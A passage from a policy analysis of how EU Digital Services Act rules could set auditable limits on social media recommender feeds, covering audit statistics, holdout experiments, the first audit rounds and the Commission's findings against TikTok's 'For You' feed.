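| Year | Abuse in ranked feed | Abuse in newest-first feed | At most 2% | At most 1.3 times newest-first | At least 10% below last year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.2% | Pass | Fail (1.5) | – |
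| 2 (election) | 2.4% | 2.0% | Fail | Pass (1.2) | Fail |
| 3 | 1.7% | 1.2% | Pass | Fail (1.4) | Pass |

Under the absolute limit, the platform fails in the election year, when people write more abuse regardless of the ranking. The relative limit isolates what the ranking adds, so the platform passes in the worst year and fails in the calmer ones. Under the improvement rule, the platform gets credit in year 3 mostly because the election is over. This rule also favours companies that start from a bad position, and a company that expected it could let abuse rise beforehand.

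For civic discourse, a limit set relative to a baseline feed is the easiest to justify, because no experiment has found a level below which hostile posts are harmless. But a platform could meet it by making the baseline feed worse. For mental well-being, an absolute cap is easier to defend. Few parents would accept a long run of self-harm videos just because a newest-first feed would have shown as many.

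### How many views an audit needs

An auditor usually works from a sample, and a small sample can't separate a feed that meets a limit from one that narrowly exceeds it. To compare two feeds, the auditor needs roughly this many views from each:

views per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prevalences. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a prevalence of 2.0% from one of 2.5% therefore requires about 13,800 views per group.

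This assumes that every view is independent. In reality, someone who has just seen one abusive post is more likely than other users to see another, so 50 views from one account contain less information than single views from 50 accounts. The correction is a multiplier:

multiplier = 1 + (views per account − 1) × correlation within an account

With 50 views per account and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 5.9, so the auditor needs about 81,000 views per group, from about 1,630 accounts. Collecting more views from each account hardly helps, because even with unlimited views per account, the auditor would need almost 1,400 accounts in each group. The Potsdam audit of TikTok had 268 simulated accounts, and the German data-donation project had 681 people. Both samples would be too small for this comparison, though neither team set out to make it.

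The 10% tolerance in the first table is stricter, because it requires distinguishing 2.0% from 2.2%. With the same correlation, that takes about 9,500 accounts per group. If a platform has a million users in a country, keeping 1% of them on the old ranking provides 10,000, which is just enough. In the smallest member states, the platform would have to keep a much larger share on the old ranking or accept a looser tolerance.

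A specification also has to state who bears the burden of proof when a measurement is too close to the limit to be conclusive. Suppose the limit is 2%, and an auditor measures 2.1% with a margin of error of 0.24 percentage points. The true figure could be above or below 2%, so the platform passes if the regulator has to prove a breach, but fails if the platform has to prove compliance.

Repeated testing also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, a platform exactly at the limit in all 27 member states would fail in at least one of them about 75% of the time. To avoid this, a regulator would have to make each national test more lenient.

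### A rule as a statistical test

Some rules don't need a definition of harmful content. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2020) studies rules that require an algorithm to behave similarly for two different inputs. One of its examples is that medical advice about COVID-19 should not depend on whether a user leans left or right. A similar rule for elections could cover information about how to vote.

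The audit has four steps:

1. The auditor invents two users who are identical except for their politics, and the platform generates a feed for each.
2. The auditor turns every relevant post into numbers, such as a political position from −1 (left) to +1 (right), and fits the same statistical model to both feeds.
3. The platform fails if the fitted models differ by more than chance would explain at an agreed false-alarm rate.
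4. The auditor repeats this for other pairs of invented users.

The auditor needs to see only the feeds, so the platform can keep its code secret and no real user's data are involved. In the simplest case, with one number per post and a known spread, the platform fails if:

(difference between the averages ÷ standard deviation)² ≥ (2 ÷ posts per feed) × c

For a false-alarm rate of 5%, c is 3.84. Suppose each feed has 30 posts, the average positions are −0.1 and +0.1, and the standard deviation is 0.4. The left side is then 0.25 and the right side is 0.256, so the platform narrowly passes. If each feed instead has 300 posts, the right side drops to 0.026 and the platform clearly fails.

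A pass means only that the auditor did not detect a difference, which is easy to achieve with a small sample, so the number of posts sampled is part of the threshold. A regulator could instead name an acceptable difference, say 0.1, and require evidence that the true difference is smaller.

Cen and Shah prove a stronger guarantee than the formula suggests. If a platform passes, no one could tell which of the two feeds a user had read from that user's decisions, even for the "most gullible user", whose beliefs follow the feed most closely. The proof assumes that posts are very numerous and drawn independently from one distribution. Posts in real feeds are not independent, because platforms space out posts by the same author or show several on one theme in a row. The test also ignores order, so a feed that bunched its depression videos together would get the same result as one that spread them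 out.

Cen and Shah also find that a platform can pass without losing revenue if it can vary some feature of the feed that doesn't affect revenue. A more varied feed passes more easily because its average is harder to estimate. They see this as aligning the interests of regulators and platforms. But on a left-right scale, a platform could also create variety by showing both users extreme posts from both sides. In the example above, doubling the standard deviation to 0.8 would cut the left side of the inequality to 0.06, and the platform would pass comfortably without improving the debate.

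*A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) applies the same idea by comparing two feeds for the same user. The ranked feed has to resemble a baseline made of content the user has agreed to see, by default a random selection from the accounts and pages they follow. The platform fails if the feeds differ too much for even one of the invented users. To limit false alarms, the auditor divides the acceptable risk among the tests. With 100 invented users and a total risk of 5%, each test has a false-alarm rate of 0.05%.

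A test of the method on artificial data used feeds of 30 posts and 1,000 simulations for each setting. Feeds further from the baseline failed more often, and slightly more varied feeds passed more often. These results confirm that the arithmetic works as intended, but they provide no evidence about any real platform.

The 2023 proposal comes from the United States, where Cen and colleagues think courts would probably strike down a legal standard for acceptable content. A baseline chosen by each user makes such a standard unnecessary. But, as they acknowledge, someone who follows conspiracy theorists can still get a feed full of conspiracy theories. The accounts people follow also partly reflect what the algorithm recommended to them earlier, as the experiment on X showed, so the baseline can contain the influence that the audit is meant to detect.

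Neither test can enforce a limit on abuse, since two equally abusive feeds would pass. They are better suited to rules against unequal treatment, such as a requirement that supporters of different parties get the same information about polling dates. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (Huleihel and Refael, 2022) extends the approach to how a feed shifts users' beliefs over time and calculates how much data such an audit requires.

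### Year-long holdout experiments

Short tests miss changes that are too small to detect individually but add up over time. Suppose a platform updates its ranking 20 times in a year, and each update raises the prevalence of abusive posts by 1% of its previous level. An ordinary launch test would not detect a rise from 2.00% to 2.02%, but after 20 updates prevalence would be 2.44%, an increase of more than a fifth.

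A holdout experiment can detect this. At the start of the year, the platform keeps a random group of users on the existing ranking while everyone else receives the updates. After 12 months, it compares the two groups. Because both lived through the same elections and news events, the difference comes from the updates. Comparing this year's figures with last year's couldn't separate the effect of the updates from the effect of those events.

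A year also gives slow effects time to appear, such as changes in which accounts people follow. Some users may leave the platform during that time, so the analysis should include everyone originally assigned to each group. Otherwise, a feed that drove away the users most upset by abuse would seem less upsetting than it was.

Holdouts also have drawbacks. If an update protects users, the people in the holdout go without that protection for a year. Unless the platform keeps retraining the prediction models behind the old ranking, they become outdated, which would make the new ranking look better than it is. Like the shorter experiments, a holdout can't capture changes in what users publish across the whole platform.

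The holdout's result also arrives too late to prevent harm. A sensible specification would use a short experiment to decide whether each update may launch, and a holdout to measure the combined effect of all the updates. It would also set in advance the interim result at which one of the two rankings is clearly doing harm and the platform must end the holdout early.

### What the audit rules require

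Article 37 audits could check thresholds of this kind, and the rules for these audits already define many of the terms needed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) defines a "test" as measurements, experiments or other checks, including checks of algorithmic systems. Auditors must justify their sample sizes and reach a "reasonable level of assurance", meaning high but not absolute confidence. A negative conclusion on any obligation makes the overall opinion negative.

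The regulation also requires a "materiality threshold", the point beyond which errors or deviations would affect the auditor's conclusions. This is different from a limit on harm, and auditors can apply it properly only if someone has already set that limit. For example, if a platform reports that abusive posts get 1.8% of views and the real figure is 2.1%, the error is material under a 2% limit because it changes the result, but it may not be under a 3% limit.

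Under the European Commission's rules, a platform gives the auditor its internal controls, measurements and benchmarks, and the auditor bases the audit criteria on them, so the limit usually comes from the platform. If the platform meets its own benchmarks but the auditor has remarks about them, the auditor should conclude "positive with comments". If a platform set a 10% limit for abusive posts and stayed below it, an auditor who thought the limit was far too high could say so, but would have trouble reaching a negative conclusion for that reason alone.

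Auditors must always test a platform's internal controls. They have to test its algorithms only if they have reasonable doubts or consider such tests necessary. For mitigation measures, they must compare how the platform addressed a risk before and after it introduced the measure. The regulation doesn't require a control group, so a platform that introduced a measure just before an election and measured abuse just afterwards could credit the measure with a drop in abuse caused by a calmer news cycle. An auditor could ask for a control group, since experiments count as tests, but doesn't have to.

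### What auditors did in the first two rounds

In the first round of audits, published in late 2024, auditors often checked whether a control existed without measuring its effect. Solarova and colleagues compared the reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, about 180 pages in all. They looked at obligations on recommender settings, advertising to minors and the use of sensitive data in advertising. These obligations are narrower than the systemic-risk duties, so they should be easier to audit.

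The auditors still applied very different standards. Platforms may not show minors advertising based on profiling if they know "with reasonable certainty" that a user is under 18. Meta's auditors took this to mean the age the user had stated. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had validated how the platform distinguishes minors from adults, but gave no accuracy figures. The reports on Facebook and Instagram were almost identical in method and conclusions, although the services differ.

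The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* covers more platforms and finds similar variation. For example, the Act requires that users can reach their recommender settings "directly and easily". Pinterest defined this as a pop-up and one click, while Snap, the company behind Snapchat, defined "easily accessible" as available to all users. The table shows how auditors checked the setting that lets users choose between recommender options. It combines both comparisons with the list of auditors in DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025).

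| Platform | Auditor | Main check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube | EY | Compared recommendations before and after changing the setting |
| Pinterest | EY | Checked that opting out of profiling affected the ranking's parameters |
| Snapchat | EY | Inspected the code and whether Snap had followed its own policies |
| Facebook | EY | Confirmed that the option was available and easy to reach |
| TikTok | KPMG | Examined how the setting worked, but lacked evidence for the whole period |

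The same firm carried out four of these five audits, so differences between firms don't fully explain the variation. Only the YouTube auditors clearly describe comparing what the feed recommended. X's auditors had to reduce their planned tests of other recommender obligations because the company's experts were unavailable.

TikTok's auditors wrote that they could not obtain enough evidence to assess every change to the recommender systems during the year. Solarova and colleagues observe that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted such limits, while other platforms received positive ones despite comparable difficulties. This gives auditors an incentive to disclose less about what they couldn't check, because their client then looks better. However, Solarova and colleagues had only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential ones may describe more testing.

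One proposal is to add behavioural audits, in which automated accounts use a platform for weeks. In the proposal's example, two sets of accounts share the same interests but differ in age, 14 to 17 and 18 to 25, and use the platform for up to an hour a day over 20 days. If the younger accounts don't see significantly fewer personalised advertisements than the older ones, the auditor concludes that the platform is profiling minors.

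That last step counts any uncertainty against the platform. With only a few accounts, even a large difference could fail to reach statistical significance, and the auditor would report a violation that hadn't happened. In Cen and Shah's test, a small sample helps the platform instead. A behavioural audit would need a sample-size calculation before the auditor could rely on a finding of either violation or compliance. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that current audits of this kind are technically demanding, artificial and hard to replicate.

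There is less evidence on the systemic-risk duties themselves. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 audit reports from the first round. Auditors mostly checked whether platforms had documented a process and linked each risk to some mitigation measure. At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when a new feature requires a risk assessment before launch, but none of those three proposed how large an expected effect would have to be to count as a "critical impact".

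Only X received negative conclusions on these duties. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, found that the company had not properly assessed how its recommender systems influence systemic risks. FTI also objected that X treated its policy of limiting the reach of borderline posts purely as a mitigation measure, even though leaving those posts up could create a risk. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress received no conclusion because the Commission was already investigating them. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had advised its members to withhold conclusions in such cases, since the Commission might have evidence that the auditors hadn't seen.

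The second round of reports came out in late November and early December 2025, without those for Temu and XNXX, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Most platforms kept their auditors. Google (2025) again used EY, which finished its work in August. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk and then hired another firm, BDO, which belongs to the same industry group. X's report (2025) covers August 2024 to June 2025, and Albert found that BDO gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation.

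KPMG (2026), itself one of the auditors, calculates that positive results rose from 72% to 79% between the two audit rounds and negative results fell from 11% to 6%. This is weak evidence that platforms improved. The published shares for positive, positive with comments and negative add up to 100% in both years, so they apparently leave out obligations on which the auditor gave no conclusion. If so, X's negative results on systemic risk dropped out of the count when BDO gave no conclusion on them, whether or not X had changed anything.

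### Researchers' access to data

Researchers could provide a check that platforms don't pay for. Article 40 of the DSA lets vetted researchers request internal data to study systemic risks and assess whether mitigation measures work. Compact counts the adoption of detailed rules for this access among the main developments of 2025. These rules, a second delegated regulation, took effect at the end of October that year.

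Researchers apply to a national regulator and must show that they are independent of commercial interests, can handle the data securely, and need the data they request. If the regulator approves, it sends the request to the platform, which has 15 days to ask for changes on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would endanger security or trade secrets. The recitals of the 2025 rules give examples of what researchers may request, including data on recommendations and the results of experiments with new features.

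The last example is probably the most useful for thresholds. Outsiders can't run a holdout on a platform, but they could ask for the results of one the company has already run. The rules don't require companies to run holdouts, so a platform that has never tested how its ranking affects civic discourse would have nothing to hand over.

Access to public data, which Article 40 covers separately, has been uneven, as ISD's problems with TikTok's research system show. The 2025 rules are meant to provide access to the non-public data that such systems leave out, but an approval that took months would be too slow to help resolve a dispute about a feed during an election campaign.

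### Gaming the metric

A platform could game an audit in several ways. Cen and colleagues point out that a platform can check beforehand, with certainty, whether it will pass their test for a given set of invented users. This helps a company that wants to comply, but a company that knows which invented users the auditor will submit can also adjust the feed for those profiles and leave everyone else's alone. Cen and Shah also warn that a platform could design the numerical description of posts so that the rule has no effect. They suggest that a good-faith effort to choose and test the features in that description would solve the problem, but a company facing a fine can't be relied on to make that effort.

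A platform could also manipulate an audit without using mathematics. It could make the feed calmer during the audit period, as Meta's emergency measures did during the 2020 experiment, though Meta apparently didn't intend to influence the results. It could also move abusive posts from the home feed to a recommendation panel that the rule doesn't cover.

Users can distort the metric on their own by changing how they post. Suppose 2.6% of views are of hostile posts, and a classifier catches 80% of those views and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. Users learn which words lower their reach and switch to sarcasm and coded terms, so the classifier now catches only 60%. The flagged share of views falls from 5.0% to 4.5%. An auditor who corrects that share with the old error rates estimates a prevalence of 1.9%, so the platform now meets a 2% limit even though users see as much hostility as before.

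The remedy is to estimate the error rates again in every audit period, using a fresh sample of posts checked by hand. A regulator could make it harder for the platform to tune its system to the audit by keeping the test accounts, the sample of posts and the exact dates secret, while publishing the quantity to be measured and its limit so that the platform knows what it has to achieve. Solarova and colleagues argue that automated audits lasting weeks or months could reveal whether a platform complies only for certain periods or certain users.

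It also helps to measure outcomes that the ranking affects less directly. A company can quickly lower measured prevalence by making its classifier more lenient, but it can't easily fake how many women councillors still post about politics, or what they tell independent researchers about whether they censor themselves. These measures are slower and noisier than prevalence, so they work better as a check on it than as a replacement.

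None of this helps much if the platform can choose a more lenient auditor. Solarova and colleagues mention rotating audit firms and publicly funded audit bodies as neglected alternatives. Rotation alone would not have prevented the problem at X, which was the change of auditor itself. If the regulator assigned the auditor and charged the platform for the work, the platform could not choose a more lenient one.

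## What the Commission has demanded and what it may lawfully demand

Even an auditor chosen by the regulator needs a limit to check against. Platforms look to the Commission to set that limit because only it can enforce the systemic-risk duties. It can publish guidelines, or open a case against a company and tell it what to change. It has done both, and its demands are much more specific for mental well-being than for civic discourse. It has not published a number that a ranking must meet in either area.

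### Guidelines on elections and on minors

The European Commission has given platforms *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) for elections and *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025) for users under 18.

The election guidelines describe changes to ranking in general terms. According to CDE Almería's *Commission publishes guidelines for the mitigation of systemic risks online for elections*, platforms should adapt their recommender systems to empower users and reduce the virality of content that threatens the integrity of elections. The guidelines give examples, such as demoting posts that fact-checkers have found false, but don't specify which signals to use or how far a post's reach should fall. They are most specific about timing, stating that measures should be in place at least one to six months before an electoral period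 and continue for at least a month after the vote.

The guidelines on minors address the value model itself. They distinguish "implicit engagement-based signals", such as viewing time and click-through rates, from "explicit user-provided signals", such as chosen topics, survey answers and reports. Platforms should prioritise the explicit signals and use the implicit ones only after assessing whether this is in the minor's best interests. The Knight-Georgetown Institute considers the guidelines the first regulatory framework to make this distinction.

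| | Elections (2024) | Minors (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signals | None named | Explicit signals first, viewing time and clicks only under conditions, no behavioural data from outside the platform |
| Defaults | None for ranking | Platforms assess whether a feed without profiling should be the default |
| Limits | Less virality for content that threatens elections | Measures against risky content, particularly when minors see it repeatedly |
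| User control | More choice over the feed | A complete and permanent reset, and feedback with a "lasting impact" |
| Legal basis | Article 35(3) | Article 28(4) |
| Status | Best practices and recommended measures | A benchmark that the Commission undertakes to apply |

Even the guidelines on minors contain no figures for ranking. For example, they recommend that platforms nudge minors towards new content after "a certain amount" of interaction, which could mean five videos or five hundred.

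Neither the election guidelines nor the guidelines on minors are law. When the Commission published the election guidelines, it said that platforms taking other measures would have to show that these were equally effective, which puts some pressure on a company that ignores the guidelines. In the guidelines on minors, the Commission goes further and accepts a limit on its own discretion, so it would need a good reason to treat two platforms differently if both followed them. But it adds that following them doesn't guarantee compliance, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

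The more precise guidelines are also based on a different duty, in Article 28, which requires online platforms run by all but the smallest companies to keep minors safe. The Commission states that these guidelines don't interpret the systemic-risk articles, so a very large platform could follow every recommendation in them and still breach Article 35.

Verfassungsblog's *Risky Recommendations* (2024) criticised the draft election guidelines as too vague, too broad and too lenient about cooperation between companies, civil society and public authorities. The final version is still vague about ranking. Better research was becoming available, and the Commission has used some of it in its guidelines on minors. Their evidence for the risks of recommender systems includes the studies by Milli and colleagues and by Piccardi and colleagues, both of which measured political hostility among adults.

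### TikTok's dispersion models

TikTok's risk report for 2025 shows what a platform does when nobody has set a limit. In the report, which Isola (2026) examines in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, TikTok calls repeated exposure to similar videos "Concentrated Content". It acknowledges that a feed based on past behaviour may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm well-being even when every video complies with its rules.

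That is already a fairly good risk scenario, with a harm and a platform component. TikTok's main countermeasure, its "dispersion models", also fits the scenario. These models are meant to avoid showing series of similar videos on themes that are acceptable in a single video but could become a problem when repeated.

The report doesn't state how much repetition the models allow. TikTok writes that it adjusts its "risk tolerance" to the latest information. It could therefore allow two sad videos in every ten this month and six in ten next month, and describe both feeds as dispersed. An outsider could not tell that the standard had changed.

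TikTok then rates the risk before mitigation as "Medium-High" in severity and "Likely" in probability, for an overall rating of "Medium-High". After mitigation, the rating falls to "Medium". But a single set of ratings covers all "Online Engagement Risks" for both minors and adults, including extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges as well as concentrated content. If repetition got worse while dangerous challenges became rarer, the rating might not change.

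The evidence for the lower rating includes the number of videos TikTok removed for breaking its policies on self-harm, suicide and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, dispersion applies to videos TikTok does not remove, so removal counts can't show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme. Suppose 60% of the sad videos in someone's feed are directly followed by another sad one, and all the sad videos comply with TikTok's rules. If TikTok doubled its removals of prohibited videos, that rate would still be 60%.

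The company appears to have had better data. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares TikTok's and Meta's European risk reports with internal documents from US lawsuits. The documents show that both companies track the effects of particular features in detail, and that very few minors, often less than 2%, adopted safety tools such as screen-time settings and break reminders. TikTok's leadership did set a numerical tolerance for lost usage, at first requiring that new screen-time tools reduce usage by no more than 5%. Many of these documents were selected by plaintiffs for their filings, but they are good evidence that such measurements exist.

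TikTok may even have run the right experiment. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report about an internal review. According to that report, TikTok made changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who killed himself in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His death alone cannot establish what the feed caused, but the control group could have shown whether the changes reduced repetition. The case is also a strong reason to require a stopping rule for any experiment that withholds a safety measure from some users.

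### The findings against TikTok

The Commission opened its main case against TikTok in February 2024. Two of its preliminary findings concern the feed's effects on well-being. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation that the company can answer, and it doesn't decide the case.

On 6 February 2026 the Commission accused TikTok of addictive design. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that it objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender, which it said could put users into "autopilot mode". *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission) suggests disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender. It doesn't specify how the recommender should change. TikTok called the findings "categorically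 false and entirely meritless".

On 6 November 2026 the Commission addressed the ranking itself. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed responds to interest in sadness, isolation or body image by showing more of the same. The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had neither properly assessed this risk nor taken effective measures against it. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026).

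Officials told journalists that they had deliberately examined videos that were lawful and within TikTok's rules, analysing about 20,000 with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts. They said that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. They kept their specific methods secret so that platforms couldn't game them. Keeping the test accounts secret makes sense, but nobody outside the case can judge how badly dispersion failed without the repetition figures.

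This time the Commission's suggested changes include disabling a specific signal, viewing time, as an indicator for recommendations. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) lists this change and three others from the press release: relying more on explicit preferences, making user controls easier to find and use, and testing the algorithm regularly. The preference for explicit signals resembles the one in the guidelines on minors, but the Commission now wants it for adults too, under the systemic-risk articles.

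A toy example can illustrate how much disabling viewing time as a signal could achieve. Suppose a feed scores each video by adding two probabilities, that a user watches it to the end and that the user likes it.

| Video | Watches to the end | Likes | Score with viewing time | Score without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sad video | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Cooking video | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

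Without viewing time, the cooking video moves ahead of the sad one. But if this user often likes sad videos, so that the probability of a like is 0.20 instead of 0.10, the sad video stays first under both formulas. The Commission describes likes as one way into a rabbit hole. Even if TikTok removed viewing time as asked, some of the users most at risk might notice little difference.

Regular tests could detect that, but only if someone has decided what counts as a failure. Measured against the six parts of an auditable threshold, the public demand is incomplete:

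| Part | What the Commission has made public |
| --- | --- |
| Quantity | How often the feed recommends similar content, without a formula |
| Population | All users, with particular concern for minors and vulnerable adults |
| Period | None |
| Baseline | None |
| Tolerance | Repetition must fall "sufficiently" |
| Consequence | A possible fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

The document that TikTok received is confidential and may be more exact. *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), an article by the German digital-rights organisation Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, estimates the maximum fine at about ten billion euros and notes that this was the fifth preliminary finding in the case. The Commission closed the part on advertising transparency in December 2025 by accepting binding commitments from TikTok, but had not reached a final decision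 on the feed.

Binding commitments may be the easiest way to set a numerical requirement. TikTok could offer a maximum repetition rate, the Commission could make it binding, and auditors could then check compliance. TikTok would know what it had to achieve, and the Commission wouldn't have to defend the exact figure against the company in court. Users or creators who lost reach might still object.

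### Investigations into civic discourse

The Commission's cases on public debate predate its finding on rabbit holes, but they have produced less that a ranking engineer can use.

In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election, which the far-right candidate Călin Georgescu had won. Local groups accused TikTok of amplifying content in his favour, and the intelligence services alleged cyberattacks and influence operations. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok soon afterwards. According to the digital-rights group EFF, the proceedings cover TikTok's political advertising policies and its recommender systems, especially the risk that coordinated or automated accounts manipulate those systems.

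That wording lets the Commission ask whether fake accounts manipulated the ranking without deciding the hardest question, which is how much exposure Georgescu deserved. But if real users had made him popular, and the value model had promoted him because of their engagement, the proceedings as described would offer no standard for judging the result. The Commission issued three sets of findings against TikTok between January and early November 2026, on addictive design, minors' accounts and rabbit holes, and none of them concerns the Romanian election.

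In April 2024 the Commission opened an investigation into Meta that covered, among other things, its policy of recommending less political content on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission suspected that the policy might breach Meta's duties, including the duty to assess risks to civic discourse. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would bring political content back, starting in the United States. The Commission's later findings against Meta have dealt with researchers' access to data, reporting tools, children under 13 and addictive design. None of these would settle whether a platform may recommend less political content.

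The Commission has been investigating X since December 2023. In January 2025 it asked for internal documents about X's recommender. A year later it extended the case to the systemic risks of X's recommender systems, including the switch to a ranking based on Grok, the AI model of Elon Musk's company xAI. The €120 million fine it imposed on X in December 2025 was for other breaches, namely its misleading blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and its restrictions on researchers.

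In November 2026, officials presented the rabbit-hole findings as the first direct challenge by EU regulators to the engagement-based recommender of a major social media platform, so the investigations of X and Meta had apparently not produced one by then.

National regulators haven't filled the gap. Article 35(2) of the DSA requires the European Board for Digital Services, together with the Commission, to publish a yearly report that includes best practices for reducing systemic risks. The Board published its first report in late 2025 and its second in July 2026. Both describe what platforms report doing, but neither names any best practices. The introduction to the 2026 report has a separate section on protecting minors, but none on elections.

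*Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), published by the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, criticises the first report. It argues that the Board needs to examine the platforms' assessments critically and draw on the detailed analyses by academics and civil society groups. This is a fair demand, because if the Board lists dispersion as a common practice without asking whether it reduces repetition, other companies may copy a measure that the Commission considers ineffective.

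### Why well-being has produced clearer demands

The same article of the DSA covers both harms, but a rabbit hole is easier to specify because the alleged harm lies in the sequence of videos one person sees. An investigator can create an account, record the feed and count the videos. The harm to civic discourse in the councillors' scenario, however, affects women who stop posting and voters who never see the feed.

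Few users would object if a platform stopped showing them long runs of videos about self-loathing, and the Commission isn't investigating any platform for showing too few of them. By contrast, it has investigated TikTok over the possible amplification of a political candidate and Meta over the demotion of political content in general. To avoid both accusations, a platform would need to know how much political content is right, which nobody has specified.

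The legal case is also stronger when children are involved, because the DSA has an article specifically for them and the law commonly limits what companies may offer them. The DSA has no comparable article for voters. Adults choose their political reading, and a government that interferes with it may have an interest in the outcome.

Martin reports that TikTok had identified some of the issues in its own risk assessments. This also helped the Commission, which could then argue that the company hadn't followed through. A company that attributes the risk to foreign agents, as several do for civic discourse, gives a regulator less to use against its ranking system.

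The Commission's demands are clearer on well-being than on political hostility mainly because the harm is easier to describe and the remedy is less partisan, not because the scientific evidence is stronger. Chapman and Steinberg cite research that associates problematic social media use with depression, poor sleep and eating disorders, but an association doesn't show how much of the harm comes from ranking. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found that its alternative feeds had no effect on adults' well-being, although those feeds weren't designed to break up rabbit holes. For political hostility, randomised experiments have shown a small effect of ranking.

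### Legal limits on ranking demands

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights would limit the Commission's ability to write equally detailed demands for political feeds, because a public authority restricts speech when it orders a company to lower a post's rank. A company that does so on its own initiative is exercising its freedom to run its business. Demotion restricts speech less than deletion does, but a post still has little value to its author if nobody sees it.

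Under Article 52 of the Charter, any restriction of a right must have a basis in law, leave the core of the right intact, and be proportionate. The law must be clear enough for people to foresee what it requires. Article 35 provides a basis for changes to ranking in general, because it lists adapting recommender systems among the possible measures. It is much less clear that a platform could infer a specific rule about hostile posts from the words "civic discourse".

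TikTok could reasonably complain if the Commission fined it for exceeding a limit on repetition that nobody had published. The accusation that it failed to assess the risk is less open to this objection, since a company can know that it has to investigate a danger without knowing the exact limit. The Commission could also order a specific improvement first and fine the company only if it didn't comply.

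A measure is proportionate if it helps to achieve its aim, no less restrictive measure would work as well, and its benefit justifies the burden on the company, users and creators.

Platforms can also rely on their freedom to conduct a business, but in November 2025 the EU's General Court rejected Amazon's argument that the duties on very large platforms violate this freedom. Courts do consider how much choice a company keeps, however. In *UPC Telekabel* (2014), the Court of Justice accepted an order to block a film-piracy site, partly because the internet provider could choose the method. Article 36 of the DSA similarly lets a platform choose the specific measures even when the Commission requires it to act in a public emergency. A maximum repetition rate would leave TikTok more choice than a ban on using viewing time. The Commission presents the ban as an example, which suggests that it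 might accept another method that worked.

The best-known account of the limits on the Commission's power over lawful speech is *The Digital Services Act's Red Line* (2024) by Martin Husovec, a law professor at the London School of Economics. He argues that the Commission may demand content-neutral design changes, but may not use the systemic-risk duties to create new rules against particular lawful content, which only a legislature can do. On this view, the Commission could tell a platform to give replies less weight when ranking posts, but could not tell it to demote criticism of immigration policy.

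In the toy feed from the earlier sections, a hostility penalty of k = 0.4 moves Post A, the attack on a rival party, from first place to last, and so does a cut in the reply weight from 10 to 3. The penalty depends on the post's content, which a classifier has to assess. The lower reply weight applies equally to an attack on a party and a request for a bread recipe. Under Husovec's distinction, the Commission could require the lower reply weight much more easily than the penalty.

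The line has two weaknesses. First, a neutral rule can have very unequal effects. Cutting the weight given to replies also hurts a councillor who asks residents what they think of a new bus route, and it might hurt one party more than another. Second, the harm in the TikTok case depends on content, even though the remedy doesn't. Officials looked for videos about sadness and body image, and they presumably would not have brought the case if the videos had been guitar lessons.

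Neutrality can also conflict with proportionality. A ban on using viewing time to recommend videos would change every user's feed, including those of people who want more guitar lessons. A narrower ban that covered only videos about depression or dieting would disturb fewer users, but the platform would have to classify lawful videos by subject, and the Commission would have to approve the list of subjects. The narrower ban may still be acceptable for protecting well-being because it doesn't favour an opinion, but the Commission would be wise to prefer the broader one for politics.

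### A repetition cap, a hostility penalty and a boost for news

Suppose the Commission ordered TikTok to show at most two videos on the same theme in any ten. Husovec's distinction would permit this cap because it would apply to every theme. The cap would clearly shorten long runs of videos on one theme. TikTok already uses dispersion models, so complying would cost it less. If the Commission is right, milder remedies such as the "not interested" button have failed.

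The number is hard to justify, because no published study shows that two in ten is safe and three in ten is harmful. A cap would also restrict people looking for company in their grief or practical help with an eating disorder, so adults should be able to switch it off. With that option, a cap would probably be lawful, and easiest to defend for minors. For political feeds, a cap by source would be safer, because it wouldn't hold back news of a major event.

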